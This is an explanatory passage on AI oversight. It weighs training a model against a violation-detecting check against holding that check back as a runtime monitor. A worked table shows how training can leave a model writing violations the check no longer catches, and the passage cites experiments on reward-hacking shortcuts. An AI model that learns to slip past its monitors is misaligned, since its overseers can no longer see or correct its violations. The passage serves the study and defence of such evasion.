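A team that keeps a check in reserve gives up a training signal, possibly its best one. The internal-state check, for example, was excellent both as a penalty and as a monitor. A team has to choose between these uses unless it has two different good checks, in which case it can train on one and reserve the other.

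### Should developers train on a check?

The argument for training against the check is that using it only at runtime doesn't change the model. The pipeline has to keep blocking and retrying messages, and some violations keep getting through. A model that rarely breaks its contract is safer than one that relies on a check to catch its violations. In the *HackTrace* experiments, penalties removed most shortcuts and led to several times as many honest solutions.

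The main objection is that training uses up the check's value as evidence. Suppose a model breaks its contract in 100 of 1,000 messages and the check catches 95 of those. The team then trains against the check until it flags only one message in 1,000. The check can't tell the team which of the last two columns describes the result:

| Per 1,000 messages | Before training | After, if missed violations stay the same | After, if they multiply |
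|---|---|---|---|
| Violations written | 100 | 6 | 31 |
| Caught by the check | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivered | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Share caught | 95% | 17% | 3% |

In the middle column, training has helped. The check catches a much smaller share of violations than before, but only because training removed the ones the check could detect. In the last column, the model writes fewer than a third as many violations as before, but six times as many get past the check. An engineer who counts only the violations the model writes would consider both results a success.

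The disagreement over training on checks is therefore largely about how often the outcome in the last column occurs. The word-based penalty in *HackTrace* clearly multiplied missed violations, and the Google run probably did too. The penalties based on internal states and code features seem closer to the middle column, at least for a few hundred steps. None of these experiments trained a model for as long as the leading models are trained.

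On this evidence, training on a check is reasonable when the check reads the harmful message itself, has been accurate on varied examples and isn't the team's only good measurement. It is a poor idea when the check reads the model's account of its own behavior. Training also helps little with rare violations, since the runtime check already stops most of them, and it could make the check less accurate.

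A team that does train can find out which column applies to it by having people label a random sample of accepted messages for violations. In a sample of 500, it should expect two or three violations if the middle column applies and 15 if the last one does. The team should draw a new sample after each round of training and keep the labels out of the next round's reward.
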